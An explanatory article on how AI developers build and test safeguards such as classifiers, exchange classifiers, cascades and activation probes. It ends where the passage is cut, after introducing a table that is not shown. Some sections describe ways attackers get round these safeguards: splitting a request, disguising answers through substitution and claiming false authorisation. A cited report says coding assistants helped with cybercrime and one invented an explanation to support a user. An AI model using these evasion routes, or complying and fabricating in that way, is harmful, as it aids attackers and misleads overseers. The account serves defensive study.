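# Safety layers that resist adversarial users: how they are designed and how they are tested

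## What is a safety layer, and whom does it have to stop?

A large language model is a program that responds to what a user types by writing text or computer code, or by operating other software. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Such a model can explain how a virus infects a cell or find a flaw in software. Much of this help is dual use, meaning that it is useful to a vaccine laboratory or a security team but also to someone who wants to hurt people. Developers therefore add safety layers, or safeguards, which are mechanisms in or around the model meant to stop it from giving harmful help. An adversarial user deliberately tries to get that help anyway, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards.

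### The path of a request

When a user asks a hosted model how to grow a respiratory virus, the first check has already taken place, on the user's account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards suffice, includes a login for this purpose. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on the "know-your-customer" vetting that banks carry out, which can extend to government-issued ID. At this point the developer knows something about the person and the account's history, but not what the user will ask. It can refuse access or decide how strict the later layers will be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, describes a more cautious refusal setting for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6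 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes the opposite adjustment, in which vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can get some dual-use help that ordinary accounts cannot, though monitoring stays on.

Next, a safety classifier, a separate model that scores text for harmfulness, reads the question. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, classifiers check every request along with whatever else the model is about to read, such as stored memories, search results and uploaded files. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that a blocked virology question may go to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and a blocked request for attack software to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice naming the model that answered. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no substitute answer. Screening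 the input can miss an innocent-looking question that has a dangerous answer, because the answer doesn't exist yet.

If the question passes, the model begins to write, but it may still decline on its own because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests. Having the whole conversation helps the model judge the request, but it is also the component the adversarial user is trying to sway. A user may not be able to tell a refusal by the model from a block by a classifier. Anthropic's API reports both as refusals and adds a category that identifies the classifier responsible.

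The two can fail separately. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in one test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the gap in the model's own training. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time.

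Another kind of detector, the activation probe, runs while the model is writing. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. When a detector of this kind fires in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's system pauses the text being sent to the user, runs a second check on it, and then either resumes or blocks the answer.

Safety layers can also screen the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's early version, which scores the answer again at every token (a word or a fragment of one) to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a set value, but it cannot take back what the user has already read. It also depends on the software around it. In one test, a participant seemed to have beaten the system completely,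 until the team found a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Checking the answer alone can also miss a harmful answer that makes sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds exchange classifiers, which judge the question and answer together, and cascades, in which a detector that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

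The last layer is a review of logged traffic after the model has responded, which can reveal patterns that no single message contains. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic to models of that class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. After a review, the developer can restrict, suspend or ban the account, and in the example safety case it also reports some users to the police. These measures come too late to stop the answer that prompted them, and they work only if the developer can link the requests to one person. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which proposes a defence that tracks each user's history, acknowledges that an attacker with several accounts may evade it and suggests stronger identity or payment checks.

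### Thresholds and errors

The system blocks, escalates or reports when a classifier's score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that a safeguard blocks. The attack success rate, which measures the opposite error, is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack obtains harmful help.

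SecureBio's results on the BioTIER test, which OpenAI published in the system card, show both errors. The table scales the results to 1,000 requests of each kind.

| Requests | Model, with safeguards | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | GPT-5.6 Sol | 662 | 338 |
| 1,000 harmful | GPT-6 Astra | 829 | 171 |
| 1,000 harmless | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 990 |
| 1,000 harmless | GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 953 |

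The newer system let through about half as many harmful requests as its predecessor but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI had also retrained the model, so the change was more than a moved threshold, but letting through fewer harmful requests usually means blocking more harmless ones. If all 171 answers count as successful attacks, the attack success rate on these requests is 17.1%. The true rate is probably lower, because SecureBio noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that answers other than refusals vary considerably in risk.

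An attack's measured success rate depends on whether the tester counts attempts or requests. An attack that works on 20% of attempts will succeed at least once on 89% of requests if the attacker gets ten independent tries at each request.

Developers can choose to err on the side of blocking too much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gains little of use.

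### Why a reusable jailbreak matters more than one bad answer

Because of the safety margin, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only one particular dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the cut-off for "most" varies between studies.

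The argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is based on what a beginner would need. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gains significantly only if the model's help is detailed and specific, covers the great majority of the questions that come up, and is reliable, since a non-expert cannot check the science. Producing a toxin or a pathogen takes many steps. If a trick works on 80% of questions and a project needs answers to twenty, the chance of getting all twenty is about 1%, assuming the successes are independent. The attacker can retry, but a beginner may not recognise a wrong or deliberately vague answer. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle by in effect turning the protected model into an unprotected one.

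OpenAI reasons in the same way about biology. It worries less about a single response that slips past one layer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. That hypothesis is about beginners, and it is weaker for people who already know most of the steps, since an expert stuck at one point needs only one good answer. In cybersecurity, a single working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can be most of what an attacker needs. In its threat model for cyberattacks, OpenAI therefore prioritizes reusable jailbreaks but also watches for narrow failures that enable an important step towards severe harm.

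### Users, third parties and people who hold the weights

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them when it reads the material for an innocent user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attack defeats, which are the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. The remedies therefore differ. Banning the user's account makes sense against a jailbreaker, but after a prompt injection it would punish the victim.

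Most of these layers cannot stop people who run open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without a login, a classifier or a log. They can also undo the model's training to refuse requests. Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, observes that attackers who can manipulate the weights can remove any guardrail, and reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that there has been much less progress on open-weight models than on closed ones. Safeguards on a hosted model can therefore protect only the capabilities that freely available models lack.

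Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access among attackers of hosted models. With full access, an attacker has the weights and can calculate how each change to a prompt alters the model's behaviour. At the middle level, the attacker sends prompts and receives the model's output scores, such as the probability of each possible next word, and so can learn even from a failed attempt whether the wording was getting closer to working. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text. An ordinary customer of a hosted model has roughly this lowest level of access, and can usually also tell when a block has occurred. Developers sometimes give testers more information. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let four private red-teaming firms (companies it authorised to attack the system and report weaknesses) see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

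Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, which is standard practice in computer security. That assumption is right for testing whether a defence can break at all, but such a test doesn't show how many people could break it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried to estimate how much a break would cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). With its automated toolkit, developing a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the likely cost for those models above $14,000. These figures assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models an experienced attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

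Patience also matters, because an attacker can divide a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent, or spread it over weeks. Anthropic set its goal with such attackers in mind. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and difficult that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

### What attackers actually type

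Many attackers need none of this sophistication. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network company Cisco, analyses prompt logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on malicious users' machines. Most of the time, the user wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied. Some users claimed to own the target, and others described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One stored a standing authorisation in the assistant's memory, so it applied to every later session. The researchers found no elaborate encoding in the logs.

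In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail scheme asked a model whether the mailing was legal, and the model objected that the messages came close to phishing. When the operator said that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, the model dropped its objection and even made up an explanation for file names that contradicted him. In another case, a user who knew little about programming got a tool for flooding websites with traffic by saying that it was for testing his own network. The model began to resist after seeing signs that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already given him the basic tool.

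Cisco Talos quotes models that refused to act on a company's systems without written proof of authorisation, but refusals were inconsistent. A model firmly refused one user's request to run an exploit against a live website, yet in other conversations he got active attacks started by saying that the site was his. Another user, after a refusal, switched to an uncensored model, which complied.

These logs can't be used to measure how often safeguards fail. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos has the logs because their owners accidentally exposed them, so careful attackers are probably under-represented. The logs also come almost entirely from hacking and fraud, and protection differs widely by subject. Davies says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, and about ten minutes to jailbreak it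 on other harmful requests. Talos's findings are good evidence that an unsupported claim was often enough to get past safeguards in ordinary cybercrime, but weak evidence about bioweapons.

Stricter refusals would not solve this problem, because they would also block honest security professionals, who make the same claims. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models "are in a tough spot" since they must also serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A classifier cannot tell from the prompt whether someone has permission to attack a server. Checks on identity and employer can supply some of that information, which is the reasoning behind the access programmes for vetted users. But attackers may pass these checks if they use compromised company accounts, as some in the Talos study appeared to do, according to Axios.

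## How does a stack of classifiers work, and how is it trained?

A safety classifier learns from examples, but real conversations in which someone tries to make a chemical weapon are scarce. Anthropic therefore had language models write the examples, a method it published in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues named the result Constitutional Classifiers because the process starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. Anthropic has since replaced that system with one that still learns from data made this way but is designed to address two weaknesses in the original.

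### From written rules to training examples

The constitution for chemical weapons has a forbidden part and a much longer permitted part. The forbidden part deals mainly with the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. It covers acquiring and producing them, preparing them for use, building them into weapons, and evading export controls or suppliers' checks. The permitted part lists ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products, batteries and school experiments, and subjects outside chemistry, such as gardening. It also lists crimes such as counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals, because Anthropic wanted this classifier to ignore harms unrelated to chemical weapons.

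To generate training data from the rules, the researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote questions in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. Even this model sometimes refuses, and a refusal labeled "harmful" would be a mislabeled training example, so another language model filtered out refusals.

The researchers then varied the wording of the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions that came before them, wrapping them in known jailbreak styles, and combining several of these changes. These changes preserve the meaning, so each example keeps its label. Training a classifier on many forms of the same forbidden question makes it less likely to rely on particular words.

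The team also had a helpful-only model write new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, including long attacks and ones that unfold over several messages. This helped the first prototype, but the team left the material out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with it were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the boundary harder for the classifier to learn. Sharma and colleagues recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer out of an unprotected model, since training on poor attacks can make a classifier worse.

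The last part of the training data was a large pool of harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than from its customers' conversations. Training on harmless text reduces false positives, which helps honest users and also lets the classifier stop more attacks. The team set a limit on false positives and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that limit, so a classifier with fewer false positives could use stricter thresholds. One limit allowed the system to block at most half a percentage point more of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

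Suppose a homework question about acids and a disguised request for a nerve agent both score 0.6. No threshold can separate them, and because homework questions are far more common, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.6 and let the disguised request through. If training on more harmless examples lowers the homework question's score to 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5 and block the disguised request without blocking the homework question.

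Adding the examples generated from the permitted half of the constitution improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifiers already had the pool of ordinary text. The researchers then removed one kind of permitted example at a time. Every removal hurt performance, including the removal of examples about crimes unrelated to chemistry, but no single kind mattered most to both classifiers. Early experiments also suggested that when a classifier blocks too much on a harmless subject, the developer can fix it by adding that subject to the permitted rules, generating new examples and retraining.

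Larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of rewording also generally improved the results. The published description is incomplete because Anthropic withheld some details to keep the system secure.

### One classifier for the request, another for the answer

For the 2025 system, Anthropic used this data to fine-tune, or further train, two language models as classifiers. The input classifier receives the user's side of the conversation inside a template that explains what counts as harmful and ends with an unfinished sentence. The classifier gives its verdict by completing the sentence, which makes the task resemble the next-word prediction that language models already do.

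The input classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, whatever the coded message is about. This is meant to prevent coded answers, which the output classifier could miss because it sees only the answer.

Scoring the answer is harder because the user sees it while the model is still writing it. The output classifier has to predict at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, but the training data has only one label for each complete answer. Training therefore compares the score at every token with that label, which is a problem because many harmful answers begin the same way as harmless ones.

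The researchers considered defining the score as either the classifier's estimate at each token or its highest estimate so far. If the estimates for four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the highest so far is 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. This second definition matches what happens in use, because with a threshold of 0.6 the system would stop at the third token, regardless of any lower estimate afterwards. Training on the highest estimate teaches the classifier to raise its score only when it is confident about the whole answer. But the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer, the one with the highest estimate, which can make training unstable.

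The solution was to begin with the first version and move gradually to the second. At token *t*, with *p* standing for the classifier's estimate, the score during training is

(1 − ω) · *p*ₜ + ω · max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

where ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 by the time training is three-quarters finished.

The researchers also tried the template method on answers, and it was more accurate than a classifier that outputs a number at every token. They still chose the per-token classifier because it made it simpler to check an answer while it was being written.

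A check of this kind can block an answer after harmful text has already appeared. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers that attacks had drawn from the model. The system blocked 96.7% of them. For the answers that the output classifier caught, the team cut the text where the system would have stopped it and had a language model judge whether the fragment was already harmful. The model judged 117 of these fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all the attempts. Late stopping was therefore a smaller problem than the 3.3% of answers that the classifiers never blocked.

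According to Anthropic, the two classifiers reduced the success rate of a separate set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. These attacks used techniques absent from the training data, but the set was fixed, so nobody adapted them to the classifiers.

The two classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's list prices and 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, its chat service. Inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens, presumably because they included earlier messages and attached documents, while answers averaged about 600. Input therefore made up about 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed.

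### What two separate classifiers miss

The 2025 design works if either the request or the answer in a harmful exchange looks harmful on its own. In further testing, Anthropic's researchers found two kinds of attack in which neither does, and described them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden request into pieces and scatters them through a longer text, such as computer code. Each piece looks harmless, and so does the whole text unless the reader puts the pieces together. The input classifier therefore lets the text through. The protected model then follows the user's instructions to assemble the request and responds to it.

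In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. Some disguises are simple encodings that a reader can recognise without any context. Others are harder to detect because they replace sensitive terms with innocent words or turn the whole subject into a metaphor. For example, an answer about chemistry can look like a text about food to anyone except the user who chose the substitutions. An output classifier receives only the answer, and more training can't supply information that is missing from that text.

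Even when these methods get past the classifiers, they make the model perform worse, because it has to do its scientific reasoning and handle the disguise at the same time. The researchers measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Without any attack, the model answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that combined splitting and disguise, it scored 49% and 32.3%. Anthropic found this only partly reassuring. The gap between the two attacks suggests that the loss depends on the method, and that attackers could probably find one that reduces performance less.

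### Reading both sides together

The exchange classifier addresses both problems by assessing the answer together with the request. It first assesses the request alone, as the old input classifier did. Then, as the model writes, it assesses each new batch of tokens along with everything that came before. It stores its earlier computations, so it does not have to reprocess a long request for each batch.

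The exchange classifier is better at catching disguised answers because the user has to tell the model which words to substitute, and a classifier that reads those instructions can use them to identify what the answer is about. It may be no better than its predecessor at spotting the pieces of a split request. But to respond, the model often has to put the pieces back together in its answer, where the classifier can still catch them because the result tends to resemble the ciphers it has already learned to block.

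Anthropic's researchers gave the ordinary input classifier the answer as well as the request, and this worked without a new training method. They also dropped the separate output classifier, although it could run alongside the combined one.

In tests, human attackers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier at roughly half the rate they did in the older design. The comparison is imperfect because the older design was protecting Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one Claude Opus 4. The researchers think this made little difference, because robustness in their earlier work had depended mostly on the classifier. The improvement is also more believable because it fits the explanation of why the old system failed.

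The newer system's classifiers used 50% more compute, though, because a larger model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, read everything. In the older system, a small model had read the answers.

### Cutting the cost with a cascade

Most conversations don't involve a forbidden subject, so a compute-heavy classifier that checks all of them spends nearly all its compute on recipes, essays and spreadsheets. A cascade screens that traffic with a classifier that needs less compute and sends only flagged exchanges to the heavier one. The first classifier can be set to flag too much, because flagging an innocent question doesn't trigger a refusal. The second classifier checks the exchange and normally lets the answer continue.

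Anthropic's cascade used about 43% of the compute needed to run the better, second-stage classifier on all traffic. The first stage read everything and used about a third as much compute as the second stage would have. It escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which added the other 10 percentage points.

The first stage accounts for 77% of that compute (0.33 out of 0.43) because it runs on all traffic. Halving the compute it uses would therefore save more than halving the share of traffic escalated. The former would reduce the total from 0.43 to 0.27, while escalating 5% of traffic instead of 10% would reduce it only to 0.38.

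Anthropic's production system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost eliminates the extra computation of the first stage by screening traffic with an activation probe. The probe uses numbers that the protected model has to compute anyway. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tried the system in a "shadow deployment", running it on real traffic alongside the existing system. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. If the probe's own computation is counted as zero, the relative computation is just the escalated share, 0.055. That is about one-eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that the researchers report.

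The table gives the compute that each system used, with the older pair of classifiers set at 100.

| System | What reads the traffic | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | One model for requests, a smaller one for answers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One model for the whole exchange | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier on everything, a larger one on about 10% | 27.8 |
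| Production system | A probe on everything, an exchange classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The cascade explains only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. Anthropic had also moved to newer classifier models and made its software more efficient, and the updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute by a factor of three.

The last column compares the classifiers with one another, not with the model they protect. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4, whereas the original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of that improvement comes from the change of model, because Opus 4 takes more compute to run and the same classifier therefore adds a smaller percentage. But the table suggests that most of the improvement comes from the classifiers themselves.

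A cascade introduces a risk that the older design did not have, because an attacker who fools the first stage doesn't have to fool the second. The second stage never sees what the first lets through, whereas the older design had separate classifiers for the request and the answer, and either could block an exchange. If the first stage of a cascade flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second correctly blocks 90% of those, the system stops about 88%. Anthropic therefore set the threshold of its first language-model stage low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had collected in its own testing. Attackers then found serious weaknesses in the two-stage cascade about as often as in the exchange classifier alone.

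The production system also changes what happens after escalation. It takes a weighted average of the scores from the probe (55%) and the second-stage classifier (45%), rather than letting the classifier overrule the probe, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a low-compute stage to decide what a higher-compute one should read, but its first stage checks only a message's topic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this arrangement for Sol, Terra and Luna, the three models it released in July. A fast classifier determines whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, the message goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that works through the case in writing before it decides. The reasoner determines which category of a detailed threat classification the response falls into,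 if any, and blocks the response if that category is high-risk.

Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack or harmful content, while OpenAI's checks for a topic. Recognising a topic is easier, because a user with a convincing story about a university laboratory may seem harmless but is still obviously talking about viruses, so the conversation goes to the reasoner. The drawback is that every biology student's homework goes to the reasoner too, which takes more compute. The output obfuscation attacks on Anthropic's system worked by hiding the topic, so a topic filter that checks only wording could also miss them.

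For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added topic classifiers that read the model's activations and kept an updated version of its older topic classifiers. If any of them flags a message, it goes to the next stage. Both models also have activation classifiers that can pause an answer, like those in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has to train and tune activation classifiers separately for each model, because the same content produces different patterns of activation in different models. External classifiers are easier to reuse across models.

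OpenAI measured the recall of the whole two-tier system, which is the share of harmful material it flagged. It used a deliberately hard test set that included borderline conversations from real traffic, examples from its investigators, and synthetic examples to fill the gaps.

| Recall on OpenAI's test set | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
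| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The system missed about one case in twenty in biology and one in five in cybersecurity. The higher miss rate in cybersecurity may reflect how similar attack and defence look in code, though the two test sets may also differ in difficulty. Recall alone isn't enough to judge a monitor, because one that flagged everything would score 100%. OpenAI published no false-positive rate alongside these figures, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's.

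The monitor restricts some dual-use help that the model's training would allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or improving a method for modifying a toxin. Because these restrictions are in a separate monitor, OpenAI can relax them for vetted laboratories without training a different model.

Both companies' systems can still miss a project that a user spreads over many conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a partial remedy for GPT-6 Astra. The company has given its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk, so that the monitors can detect abuse that spans conversations.

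### Guards that read the policy as they work

Anthropic and OpenAI both start with written rules but apply them at different stages. Anthropic uses its constitution to shape the training data before deployment, so it has to generate new examples and retrain to change a rule. OpenAI's safety reasoner receives the policy each time it classifies content, which lets OpenAI change a rule by editing the text.

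OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presents a version of this tool that anyone can download. It consists of two open-weight guard models, which are built to judge content rather than chat. The user supplies a policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The policy can cover subjects other than weapons, so a gaming forum could write one to find posts about cheating. OpenAI trained the internal tool on which these models are based with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts.

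When OpenAI launches a new model, it often uses this flexibility to start with strict policies and adjust them as it learns what people do with the model. Reasoning takes time and compute, so OpenAI puts a fast filter in front of the reasoner. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because it may include other work, such as the step-by-step checks that OpenAI runs on generated images and video.

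OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the larger guard model with three others. In the first test, each model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if every verdict was right. The other two tests use existing moderation datasets and are scored by F1, which is high only if a model catches most of the bad content and rarely flags anything else.

| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
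|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before guard training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A score of 46.3% can reflect fairly high accuracy on each policy. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. It is more useful to compare the guard model with the model OpenAI made it from. Guard training added about 14 percentage points when the model had to apply several policies at once, but less than three on the two ordinary moderation sets. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to follow unfamiliar rules more than its ability to recognise familiar kinds of abuse.

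For a fixed and well-understood danger, a classifier with the rule trained into it may still be the better choice. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform its guard models. Sharma and colleagues had found something similar when they compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that received only written instructions. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less, even when the larger model could reason step by step or had 32 worked examples. However, the larger model had no special training in applying policies, so the result doesn't show how a modern guard model would compare.

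The open guard models' resistance to adversarial users is also uncertain. OpenAI tested them against jailbreaks as chatbots, a use it advises against. Those tests measure whether the models will write harmful text, not whether an attacker can get harmful text past them.

In a more relevant chatbot test, a user's message tries to make the model say a phrase that its standing instructions forbid. The larger guard model resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the model it came from. The smaller one resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for its original. The guard models did worse than the originals on most tests of this type, and OpenAI says that more research is needed to understand why. This weakness is a concern because a guard reads text that an adversary may have written, although these tests do not show that it carries over to classification. The guard's written reasoning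 is not a reliable safeguard against such errors, since OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy. Because the weights are public, an attacker can also practise on an exact copy of the guard without sending any messages to the service it protects.

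## Can the model's own activations reveal an attack?

An activation probe reuses the protected model's own computations, so it adds little computation and a developer can run it on every token. It may also catch disguised requests. To answer an encoded question, the model has to work out what the question means, and its activations may then carry a meaning that the text hides. Probes catch most attacks in some fixed test sets, but they have done much worse against prompts optimised by an automated search.

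### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Activations depend on context, so the word "culture" produces different activations in a question about bacteria than in one about opera. A single activation rarely has an obvious meaning, but some combinations are reliably high when the text concerns a particular subject.

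A linear probe uses one such combination. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

*p*ₜ = σ(**w** · **a**ₜ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here **a**ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The total inside the brackets is the logit, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes 0.95. For example, with three activations of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the logit is 1.5 and the probability of harm is 0.82. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, and does not change the protected model.

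### Training on labels for whole exchanges

Like Anthropic's earlier output classifier, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* has to score every token but learns from one label per exchange. The researchers changed ordinary training in two ways.

First, they averaged the logits over a window of 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens each have a logit of −2 and one odd word has a logit of 8. That word alone would give a probability of harm above 0.99. The average logit across all 16 is about −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.2, so the word does not trigger a block. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

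The second change concerns how much each token counts in training. Take two exchanges that both open with a general question about how pesticides work. One goes on to instructions for a nerve agent, and the other stays harmless. Standard training treats the shared opening as harmful in the first exchange and harmless in the second, which pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on text that is in fact harmless. The researchers instead gave each token a share of the total penalty that depends on its own score:

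loss = Σₜ *c*ₜ · ℓ(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), where *c*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ)

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a probability far from the label. The general formula also divides the logits by a temperature, which was 1 here. If the opening tokens have logits of −4 and the later harmful ones have logits of 3, each opening token counts about 1/1,100 as much as a later one. The probe can then score the opening as harmless in both exchanges with almost no penalty.

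In a harmless exchange, the same rule penalizes false alarms heavily, because a token with a high score gets most of the weight. This suits a system that cuts off the answer after a single flag. Each change lowered the attack success rate, and the two together lowered it most. They also worked better for the probe than the gradual training method Anthropic developed for its 2025 output classifier.

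### What the probe costs and what it catches

Each weight in a probe or classifier takes one multiplication and one addition per token. A probe that reads all 4,096 activations in each of a model's 46 layers therefore needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

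The researchers tested the newer probe, which read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of Anthropic's two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. It did worse when it used fewer layers.

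The 1.4% figure may be too low because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even late in the answer. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

The scores of the two external classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the probe's scores agreed with those of the larger classifier, which suggests that the probe and the larger classifier fail on different attacks. If so, averaging their logits can correct some errors. For example, if the probe gives a jailbreak a logit of −1 and the classifier gives it 3, the average is 1, and a system with a threshold of 0 blocks it. If both give it −1, the average is also −1, and the system misses it.

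Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone, while combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks they tested on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### Long prompts and long tasks

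*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, caused by long prompts. Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. It trained them on short prompts, but users can also submit a whole code repository. The simplest probe averages its score over the entire prompt, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about 0.01% of the average, and the rest outweighs it.

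The design selected for further tests scores every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest score, so a short harmful passage still stands out in a long prompt. But a longer prompt also offers more chances for a false alarm. One variant missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but the training cost 22 times as much.

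The table gives the error rates on four of the team's nine test sets. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into narratives.

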